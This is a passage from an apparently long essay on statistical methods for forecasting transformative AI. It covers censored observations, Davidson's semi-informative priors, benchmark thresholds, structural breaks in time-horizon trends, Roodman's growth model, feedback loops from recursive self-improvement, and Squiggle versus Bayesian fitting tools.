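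*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Four companies over 11 years give at most 44 yearly observations, and Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for most of the period. Compute and labor came out as substitutes in the baseline model, but as complements in a second model that accounts for how large state-of-the-art AI systems have become.

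One way to estimate the elasticity is to compare the change in the mix of inputs that companies buy with the change in relative prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using 8 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is log 8 / log 2 = 3, so compute and researchers are substitutes. But suppose also that a useful experiment has to be run at the scale of the newest systems, and now needs 10 times as much compute. The company can then afford only 0.8 times as many experiments per researcher, and each one costs 5 times as much relative to pay. Measured in experiments, the same purchases give an elasticity of log 0.8 / log 0.2, or about 0.14, which makes the two complements.

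A small sample adds noise to either estimate, but more years of company accounts might not resolve this disagreement, which depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that if experiments do have to grow, AI could not cause an explosive acceleration through software alone, but it calls it unclear whether they do. A Bayesian modeler could give each possibility a prior weight. If both explain the same purchases equally well, the data will not change those weights. AI companies could get more relevant evidence by recording how often a result from a small experiment still holds in a full-sized system.

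## Can a milestone that has never happened have a likelihood?

Timeline models predict when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers can observe time horizons and purchases of computing power, but nobody has observed such an arrival. A modeler may therefore seem to have nothing to compare the prediction with, and no choice but to propagate the priors.

Other fields routinely treat the fact that an event has not happened as data. If none of 1,500 patients reacts badly to a drug, doctors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 500. When timing matters, they use survival analysis, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes as the study of how the probability of failure increases with time. It centers on S(t), the probability that the failure has still not happened at time t. When a medical trial ends, some patients are usually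 still alive, and the statistician knows only that they will die later. Each of them is a censored observation, meaning that the event is known not to have happened by a given time. Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so the statistician includes each one with a likelihood of S(t).

The same works for a timeline model. With θ for the inputs and T for the date of arrival, the likelihood is

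f(t | θ) if the milestone arrived at time t

S(t | θ) = P(T > t | θ) if it has not arrived by time t

where f is the probability density of T. A forward simulation already contains everything the second line requires. In the toy model each draw of the inputs gives a single date, so S is 1 if that date is still to come and 0 if it has passed. The modeler updates by deleting the draws whose date has passed.

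### "Not yet" in the toy model

With g fixed at 0.5, the largest training run grows from 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 to 10²⁷ in 2026. If the milestone has not arrived by then, R must be above 10²⁷. The normal(34, 4) prior on log₁₀ R put only 4% of its probability below that. Removing that 4% raises the mean from 34 to about 34.4 and delays the central date by about nine months. If g varies too, the modeler deletes 4.7% of the draws, and the mean of g falls from 0.5 to 0.494.

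The likelihood exists, but it provides only weak evidence here because the prior put little probability on the milestone arriving by 2026. A more optimistic modeler might have a normal(28, 4) prior for log₁₀ R. With g at 0.5, her central date would be 2028, and she would give a 40% chance of arrival by 2026. Observing that the milestone has not arrived rules out that 40%, raises her mean to 30.6 and moves her central date to 2033. The evidence also gets stronger the longer the milestone fails to arrive. If it has still not arrived in 2036, when the largest run reaches 10³² FLOP, even the original prior loses 31% of its probability, and its central date moves to 2044.

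However long the wait, the milestone's absence can only count against low requirements. In 2026, S is 1 for every requirement above 10²⁷ FLOP, so the absence doesn't help distinguish a requirement of 10³⁰ from one of 10⁴⁰. Cotra's truncation of low training requirements was an update of this type, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

### A forecast made from failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) built a forecast around censored observations. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

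He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, and that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Treating each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

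Davidson rejected this answer because the rule implies that, in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction that removes this dependence on units. After n years with no event, it gives a chance of m/(m + n) for the next m years. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next 16 is again 20%, so the correction does not make the rule less optimistic.

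Davidson's remedy was to let the user choose the chance of success on the first trial. Call it 1/N, and give p the prior

p(p) ∝ (1 − p)^(N − 2)

which has a mean of 1/N. The likelihood of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, the survival probability again. Multiplying the two gives

p(p | n failures) ∝ (1 − p)^(N + n − 2)

This has the same form as the prior, with N + n in place of N, so its mean is

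P(next trial succeeds | n failures) = 1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials, and canceling, gives

P(success within m trials | n failures) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

The prior is equivalent to having already seen one success and N − 1 failures, which Davidson calls virtual. Changing the number of virtual successes to v replaces n with n/v in the formula for the next trial, so a smaller v makes failures count for more. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

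### Do the choices decide the answer?

The user of this framework has to choose N, the start date and what counts as a trial. If those choices determine the result, the update has no real effect. The formula makes this easy to check for N and the start date. The table compares the chance of success in the first 16 years of research with Davidson's figures for the 16 years after 2020.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, before any failures | 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures |
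|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

After decades of failure, someone who thought AGI would be easy has to change her mind a great deal, while someone who expected it to take centuries has learned almost nothing. The objection is therefore right about low forecasts, as Davidson stressed, because a probability well below 5% comes from the initial opinion and not from the failures. But it is wrong about high forecasts, because the failures do limit those. With calendar years as trials, one virtual success and a start in 1956, every first-trial probability up to one half gives a forecast of at most 20%.

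Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, centered on 1/300. He based it on comparisons with other kinds of projects. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for having picked only successes. He also used a survey of notable mathematical conjectures, in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. He had the best data on the conjectures but considered them the least relevant comparison.

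The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the central figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%, though it raises Laplace's from 20% to 43%. Counting from 5000 BC lowers the central figure to 0.22%, but that gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the figure was 3.1%.

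The definition of a trial has a larger effect. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, would get the same forecast as with calendar years. His preferred estimate of AI's growth was about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains as many trials as roughly 2.5 years of growth at 4.3%. Putting n = 159, m = 40 and N = 300 into the formula gives 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. The other growth estimates he found range from 3% to 21%, which gives forecasts of 3.2% to 11%. When he defined trials by the computation used in the largest training run, his central forecast was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a late start. The forecasts are higher under these definitions because they depend on a prediction that research and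 computing will keep growing quickly, and the failure to build AGI so far provides no evidence for that prediction.

He combined the versions by giving each a weight and updating the weights according to how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI. Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights. The chances of 64 failures in a row are 12%, 61% and 94%, so the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. This update lowers the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

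Davidson at first thought this update was optional, but then found an argument that it is necessary. In his example, a button is equally likely to be a dud or to make a sound on half of all presses. Someone who never updates those odds gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, so he gives three silent presses a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button is a dud, so the probability of three silent presses must be at least 50%. The same argument applies to the fixed odds of different training requirements in Davidson's later takeoff simulation.

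AGI may also be impossible. Laplace's rule excludes this from the start, because a smooth prior on p gives no weight to p being exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) examines a prior that puts half its weight on impossibility. After 64 failures, this lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1/66 to 1/66², or 1 in 4,356. Davidson's forecast changes far less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 20% initial weight on impossibility, that weight grows only to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. Haldane's rule lowers the forecast so much more because it also assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year if AGI is possible, which makes decades of failure look like near-proof that it is impossible.

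Davidson's final estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Sarma and colleagues value the framework mainly as a check on models built from technical details, which may share the same errors. The check would be more useful if the framework had a track record. Davidson wanted to try the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*, which uses mathematical conjectures, suggests testing semi-informative priors on events that could happen within a few years.

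### From the benchmark to the milestone

Davidson's framework deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Most modelers want to use that information, and they face a harder problem than the missing arrival date. Let h(t) be a measured proxy for progress, such as the time horizon, and let h* be the level at which the milestone occurs. The arrival date is when h(t) reaches h*. Measurements of AI systems provide evidence about h(t), but their likelihood does not contain h*. If the modeler's opinions about the two are independent, all that the data add about the threshold is that AI has not reached it:

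p(h* | data) ∝ p(h*) for h* above the present level, and 0 below it

The milestone's absence so far is another censored observation, and it is equally likely under every threshold above AI's present level. Suppose a modeler knows that the time horizon will double every 4.3 months, but thinks the threshold could be anywhere from one month of work to 100 years, the range Kokotajlo allowed when he set it by hand. Getting from the lowest threshold to the highest would take about 10 doublings, or 3.7 years. More measurements of the time horizon would not shorten that interval until AI began to pass the lower thresholds.

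A proxy can also leave it unclear what AI does well. If an AI agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate declines exponentially with the length of the task, and its 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Ord found that this model explained METR's early results well. Later analyses found that success declines more slowly on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the risk of failure per minute falls as an agent works through a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks would produce the same curve.

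Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1 risk of failure per hour of work and half carry a risk of 1, and that neither risk ever changes. At the start the average is 0.55. Of the attempts still going after five hours, 99% are on the safer tasks, so the average has fallen to 0.11, although no task became safer. Whether risk falls during each task or only differs between tasks matters for a milestone that requires almost every cognitive task. An agent whose risk falls during each task may well be able to finish long projects of any kind once it gets through the early stages. If the tasks only differ in risk, the agent remains bad at half of them, and a rising average horizon could hide that. *Within-task hazards* proposes running the same task repeatedly to separate the two explanations, because the success curve alone cannot distinguish them.

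AI companies also have to connect a test score to something that has not happened. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind defines levels of capability at which people could misuse a system to cause severe harm, and maps them to measurable test scores. A company can deliberately set such a score too low if it is willing to prepare its safeguards early. Forecasters can't build in the same margin, because an error in either direction makes the forecast wrong, and a threshold that is too low gives a date that is too early.

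### Easier milestones on the way

Modelers can partly remedy this by adding milestones that should come sooner. Suppose an easier milestone in the toy model needs G orders of magnitude less effective compute than the final one, and g stays at 0.5. The modeler's prior for G is normal(5, 2), independent of R.

If even the easier milestone has not arrived by 2026, R must be above 10²⁷ × 10ᴳ. That excludes 33% of the prior instead of 4% and delays the central date by almost four years instead of nine months. Davidson's takeoff simulation used such evidence to reject impossible draws.

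If the easier milestone arrives in 2026, the modeler learns much more. The final requirement R must then be 10²⁷ × 10ᴳ. Combining this with the prior on R gives log₁₀ R a mean of 32.4 and reduces its standard deviation from 4 to 1.8. The central date moves from 2040 to 2037. But the estimate of G hardly changes, from 5 ± 2 to 5.4 ± 1.8. The estimate of R is now less uncertain, but it rests mostly on the modeler's prior opinion about G, the distance still to go. A series of such milestones could provide evidence about the typical distance between them, which would help estimate G if the last step resembles the earlier ones.

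Davidson's extension of his model shows that the forecast can depend heavily on knowing what remains to be done. He supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements and that at least one is still missing. When he kept the chance of success in the first century of research at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, close to the original 4.2%. But if the forecaster knows that three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of attempts, even Laplace's optimistic prior gives only 0.8%, because each has a 20% chance and all three must succeed. He also noted that his framework suits some goals badly, such as building a large settlement on Mars. We can already tell that this won't happen next year, because the preparations would be visible by now. For such goals he suggested forecasting when the first clear signs will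 appear.

### Has it happened yet?

A censored observation is useful only if people can tell that the event has not occurred, but AGI has no agreed definition. Davidson defines it as a system that can match any human at no greater cost. Shah and colleagues require performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, with no condition on price. A system that did expert work at ten times an expert's salary might meet their definition but would not meet Davidson's. One reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, doubted that a "first trial" has a definite meaning and suggested that AGI might come in degrees.

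A likelihood can allow for some of this. Let m be the chance that observers would still answer "not yet" after the milestone had in fact arrived. Then

P("not yet" | θ) = S(t | θ) + m × (1 − S(t | θ))

With m = 0.2, requirements below 10²⁷ FLOP keep a fifth of their probability in the toy model, so the update removes 3.2% of the prior instead of 4%. Disputes over the date of an easier milestone also change the result little, because the distance to the final milestone is more uncertain. A standard error of two years in that date corresponds to one order of magnitude of compute, which would give R a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1.8.

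The problem is worse if people mean different things by the milestone, because then there is no single R to estimate. Davidson conceded that he would probably make the same judgments about the first-trial probability for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI. A modeler can avoid the ambiguity by defining the milestone as a particular score on a particular test. Anyone can then check whether it has happened, but the forecast is only about the test, and the modeler still has to judge how far that score is from AI that transforms the economy.

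## Do breaks in the trend make past data useless?

Almost every measurement of AI progress comes from a time when people did nearly all AI research, while takeoff models describe a time when AI does it. So a modeler can accept that data exist, and that even the fact that a milestone hasn't been reached has a likelihood under the model, and still refuse to fit the model because the fitted values would describe a process that is about to end.

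In statistics, a structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, after which old parameter values no longer hold. Existing data may already contain some breaks, for example if a new training method made time horizons double faster. Forecasters then have observations from before and after the break and must decide how much weight to give the older ones. Most of the automation of AI research is still to come, so nobody has observations from after it.

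The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in 1976. Economists were predicting the effects of new policies with models fitted to past data. Lucas objected that the fitted relationships depended on how people behaved under the old policies, and that people would behave differently under new ones. For example, high inflation had tended to come with low unemployment, but if a government tried to exploit this, workers and firms would come to expect inflation and the relationship would weaken. Similarly, a company with a million cheap AI researchers would not organize its work like a company with a thousand human ones, so a return to research measured at the human company might not apply to the AI one.

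Lucas's critique is a good reason to distrust extrapolated trends, but not a reason to prefer judgment to fitting. Davidson's value for the return to software research also came from years when humans did the research, and it is no more likely to hold because the model wasn't fitted. Lucas wanted economists to use data to estimate things that a new policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences, and work out the new behavior from those. Davidson attempts something similar in his automation equations, which change who does the research but keep the return to research fixed.

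### Choosing a window

The doubling time of the time horizon depends heavily on where the series starts. The first two columns below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column shows how long the horizon would take, at each rate, to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 125 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Systems released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 125 years of work |
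|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 8.3 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 5.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 3.8 years |

All three rates come from measurements, but the choice among them changes the date by more than four years. A forecaster who thinks progress changed in 2024 should drop the older systems, but a shorter window makes the estimate noisier. If systems come out at a steady rate, halving the window makes the standard error of the growth rate about 2.8 times larger. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 but no interval for the period since 2024.

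Some of the apparent speedup comes from changes in measurement. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the longest series joins old measurements to new ones. In March 2026, METR also fixed a modeling mistake that had inflated the horizons of the strongest systems by making the fitted curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and a doubling time of 89 days gives about eight doublings in two years. If the correction grew steadily over those two years, the doubling time would rise only to about 92 days.

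Later data show much the same pattern. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, lists a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series, which covers 26 systems released up to April 2026, and about 129 days since 2023. Epoch AI also found faster progress after April 2024 in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

A reader of Moss's analysis tested for a break directly. He refitted the model with a trend made of two straight lines, allowed for errors in the human task times, and let the data choose where the lines meet. The bend landed in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before it. That is a much bigger jump than METR's windows suggest, perhaps because few of the tested systems came out before the bend. He then compared this model with a single straight line by Bayesian stacking, which chooses the mixture of models that best predicts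 data left out of the fit. The bent trend got 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, and he regarded the result as a slight preference for the bend. (Stacking weights are also not probabilities, so this does not mean a 64% chance that a break occurred.)

A forecaster who accepts the break still has to decide how long the new pace will last. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted a possible speedup, but based on only six data points. The post estimates current growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, and predicts the slowdown will come once this takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. If so, the speedup that began in 2024 is temporary, and neither the long window nor the short one gives the right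 rate for the 2030s.

New systems should eventually show which rate is more accurate, but one system is not enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 6.9 hours using the slowest rate in the table and 9.4 hours using the fastest. METR's estimate of about 12 hours is closer to the fast prediction, but the estimate without the public tasks, 7.2 hours, is closer to the slow one.

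### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of growth

Researchers can instead fit one model across several apparent breaks. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did this for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He built it from historians' estimates of population and income per person, assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year at the start, and gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones.

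In rough form, his equation is

growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shock

where Y is world product, s reflects how much output people reinvest, and δ is depreciation. B describes how growth changes as the economy gets larger. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output can reach infinity at a finite date.

Roodman estimated all of these values together by maximum likelihood, which finds the combination that makes the observed history most probable. He used no priors, so the fit is not Bayesian. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. A single accelerating process roughly reproduces both the agricultural and industrial revolutions,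 which look like breaks to a historian.

The same fit puts the median date for infinite output at 2047. Roodman thought this showed that the model leaves out something that must eventually matter, such as natural resources, and that long-run growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

The model fits recent decades badly, with each observation from 1960 onward sitting lower in its predicted distribution than the one before. When Roodman refitted the model using only the data available before each observation, the recent figures again came out low, while those from the first century of the industrial revolution came out high. But the model can't represent a shift to a slower period, because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone and counts every shortfall as random variation.

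A rough calculation without shocks or depreciation has output reaching infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.6% a year, so output would reach infinity about 50 years after 2019, around 2069. For that to happen in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year.

Roodman was reluctant to declare a break whenever the model fit poorly, because any misfit can be explained away like that. He still accepted one break and preferred to leave out estimates from before 10,000 BCE, partly because the evolution of language may have changed how technology accumulates. With those estimates included, the fitted model gave our ancestors of a million years ago a 98% chance of never taking off. When it was fitted without them and started from 10,000 BCE, takeoff was almost certain.

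*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years by a change in family size. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and raised output further. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, and that loop weakened. This explanation is close to the remedy Lucas wanted, because a model that includes population can use data from both periods. It also gives a reason to think growth could accelerate again, since extra output could be spent on AI that does the work of more people.

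### Treating breaks as random events

Forecasters can use data from before a break without assuming that the process never changes. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) presents a Bayesian model in which breaks occur at random, both in the past and over the period being forecast. The parameters stay fixed between breaks, and each break brings new parameters from a common distribution, which the model estimates from the size and duration of earlier regimes. The forecast averages over the possible dates of past breaks, the number of future breaks and the parameters that might follow each one. On interest rates for US Treasury bills, the model predicted new data better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly far ahead.

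In the toy model, breaks matter more the further ahead we forecast. Suppose effective compute is known to be growing by 0.5 OOM a year now, a break has a 10% chance of happening each year, and each break draws a new growth rate from normal(0.5, 0.2). Expected growth over ten years is still 5 OOM, but breaks alone give it a standard deviation of about 1 OOM, compared with 0.14 OOM over two years. Ignoring breaks therefore has little effect on a short-run forecast but makes a forecast for the 2030s badly overconfident.

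This method also doesn't require forecasters to pick a window of data. It weights data from before a possible break by the probability that the break didn't happen. Even if the break did happen, those data help estimate how much rates differ between regimes.

There is much less data on time horizons than on interest rates, though. Suppose the trend broke only once in about seven years, in 2024, and we started with a uniform prior over the number of breaks per year. The 95% interval for the frequency would then run from one break every 29 years to one every 15 months. We can learn even less from a single break about how large breaks tend to be, so the prior would determine most of the answer.

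A new kind of break is even harder to model. If AI multiplied the toy model's growth rate by ten, the new rate would be 5 OOM a year. That is more than 22 standard deviations from the center of the distribution for new rates, so the model would assign it almost no probability. A modeler can add a second type of break for the automation of research, with its own probability and size, but past breaks provide no evidence about its size, and the only historical evidence about this break is that it hasn't happened yet.

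### Does partial automation already provide data?

That would leave only judgment if automation arrived all at once. But AI already does part of the work of AI research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and research improves AI. They ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, with no further growth in staff or computing power. In simplified notation, its strength is

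L = r × u × c

Here r is the return to research, as in Davidson's model. The second factor, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The factor c is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if L is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set c to 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. With these values, the loop is self-sustaining if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

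Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for u, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, made them four times as productive. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives a u of 0.087, or about 9% per point, and L is then 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

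A feedback loop below 1 still increases progress, but it doesn't make progress keep accelerating. At 0.56, each gain in research effort eventually produces about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times the progress it would have produced without feedback.

The conclusion depends at least as much on r as on u. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. If research effort still triples, r would be 2.1. The table repeats the calculation for several measures the paper reports of AI's effect on productivity, spreading each over the same 16 points.

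| Measure of AI's effect | Gain per point | L if r = 1 | L if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers, low end: 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| METR survey, high end: 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic engineers' estimate: 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer: 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 1.8 |

The measures cover different people and periods, and lines of code are a poor guide to research output. Research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Even so, the range in the table extends well above and below 1. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

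The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The choice of window matters here just as it does for time horizons, and there are fewer observations to base it on.

Early automation may mislead in the other direction, because rapid gains from AI agents could stop once the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares these agents to orchard robots that so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate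 exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from an already highly optimized version and made only small contributions.

The method is subject to a version of Lucas's problem. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r from two growth rates, much as Davidson did. The result is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate, and they do not expect the rate to stay constant if AI starts to drive its own improvement. They also assume that AI and human research effort run into diminishing returns in the same way, which lets them apply data on people to AI.

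Data from steady growth can't separate the two exponents behind r, and they can't always distinguish between models with different structures either. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, T training compute and C the resulting capability. The usual model is C = A × T. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and T have grown together from 1 to 1,000, both formulas give a capability of one million. If AI researchers then improve the algorithms a hundredfold with no new chips, the first formula gives 100 million and the second still gives one million.

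Evidence other than the break itself could also distinguish these formulas. The extreme version already looks too strong, because people in the language model contest found large improvements without making the model bigger. Other research cited in the paper suggests a milder version, with algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which AI companies could make now, while people still do most of the research.

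## Do habit, tools and purpose explain it?

A modeler could cite a lack of data or the risk of a break as a reason for not fitting a model. Other causes may go unmentioned. AI forecasters may run their models forward because their colleagues do, because their software makes it easy, or because they wanted the model for something other than its best estimate.

The explanation from habit, tools and purpose is a claim about motives, and modelers seldom say why they didn't do something. Kwa comes closest, but the reason he gave for not testing his model on past data was about the data, not habit. Davidson's worry about counting evidence twice explains only one missing step. Cotra explained her rough update but not why she stopped there. Any further claim about motives has to be inferred from what the modelers built and what they said it was for.

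### Software with no place for data

Guesstimate is an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. A user types "5 to 10", and the site turns this into a distribution and runs the simulation. Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, grew out of that input box, according to ozzie (2021), in *Squiggle Overview*. In Squiggle the toy model takes three lines:

requirement = normal(34, 4)

growth = normal(0.5, 0.2)

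arrival = 2020 + (requirement - 24) / growth

Squiggle doesn't support Bayesian inference, so the user can't add a fourth line with last year's measured growth and have the other distributions update. Its developers list this among its weaknesses. *Some thoughts on Turing.jl* (2022) compares Squiggle with Turing, a package that does support Bayesian inference, and calls the omission "kind of weird" in a language made for manipulating distributions. But it also praises Squiggle for running a similar model in seconds, which lets the user try one idea after another.

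That model draws an average m and then two values, x and y, that scatter around it. Suppose m's prior is normal(0, 1) and the scatter has a standard deviation of 1. Squiggle can predict x and y, but it can't use measurements of them to update m, which stays at 0 ± 1. With the same assumptions, a Turing user can enter measurements, say x = 1.5 and y = 2, and get an updated m of 1.17 ± 0.58.

Squiggle's developers meant it for writing beliefs down. *What is estimational programming*, by a contractor for the institute that develops Squiggle, distinguishes it from tools for updating beliefs. For example, if two people each save their view of the world as a Squiggle file, a computer can list the lines on which they differ. Someone who does most of their modeling in Squiggle gets a lot of practice stating priors and almost none writing likelihoods. That probably affects how they build timeline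 models, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The dates rule out a stronger version of this explanation. Squiggle became a programming language in 2021, a year after Cotra circulated her report. She had written her model in Python, according to her announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Python already had well-developed libraries for Bayesian fitting. *What is estimational programming* does criticize Python notebooks, but for needing 15 lines of code to plot a distribution when Squiggle needs one. Squiggle's users later got some inference too. *Announcing squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle* describes a Python version with Bayesian networks, which it fits by rejection sampling, drawing from the priors and keeping only the draws that agree with the data.

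The simplest update is to delete the toy model's draws whose arrival date has passed. This takes one line of Python, so a lack of tools can't explain why someone would leave it out.

### What a full fit would have cost

Stan, which Moss used, and PyMC, a similar program, require more work. The modeler has to specify a likelihood, which means assuming an error for each measurement. For the toy model, this might take one line that sets the standard deviation of yearly growth measurements around g to 0.4. For a takeoff model, the modeler would have to decide, with no reference values to look up, how far to trust each series on chip prices, research spending and algorithms, whether their errors are related, and how wrong the model's own equations might be.

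Fitting the model also requires running it many thousands of times. *Getting Started with Bayesian Statistics*, a free introduction to Stan for practitioners, teaches the usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The computer moves step by step through possible combinations of inputs, recalculating the prior and the likelihood each time, and spends more time on combinations where their product is high. Each sequence of steps is called a chain. Four chains of 2,000 steps, with about 16 evaluations per step, need 128,000 runs of the model. Epoch AI ran Davidson's model 10,000 times for its main analysis. If each run took a second, Epoch AI's simulation would take just under 3 hours on one processor, and the fit would take 36 hours, or 9 on four processors. That is inconvenient, but a research group could easily manage it.

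Run time may still have been a nuisance. When Epoch AI released the takeoff model, it invited people experienced in optimizing large Monte Carlo analyses to get in touch. Stan also works best when small changes in the inputs make small changes in the output, but Davidson's model has a switch at the moment investors "wake up". A modeler would have to smooth the switch or use a slower method.

A first attempt can use much less computation by reusing the 10,000 existing runs. The modeler weights each run by its likelihood, so that runs that contradict the data count for little. This stops working when the data are informative, because too few runs keep any meaningful weight. If each of four independent observations agrees with a fifth of the runs, only 16 of the 10,000 agree with all four. But a modeler who believes that the data are weak should expect most runs to keep meaningful weight, so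 this method should need almost no further computation. Most of the work is in writing a defensible likelihood.

### Models for readers to fill in

The modelers have a better defense than inconvenience, which is that they were building frameworks for readers to use with their own assumptions. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that many inputs were not "pinned down well". She asked people not to circulate the key graphs in isolation. A notebook let readers enter their own inputs and compare their forecast with hers, Davidson's and that of Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Her template spreadsheet gives each of the six anchors a weight of 17%, as a placeholder for the reader to replace. Epoch AI's website for the takeoff model has a similar "playground".

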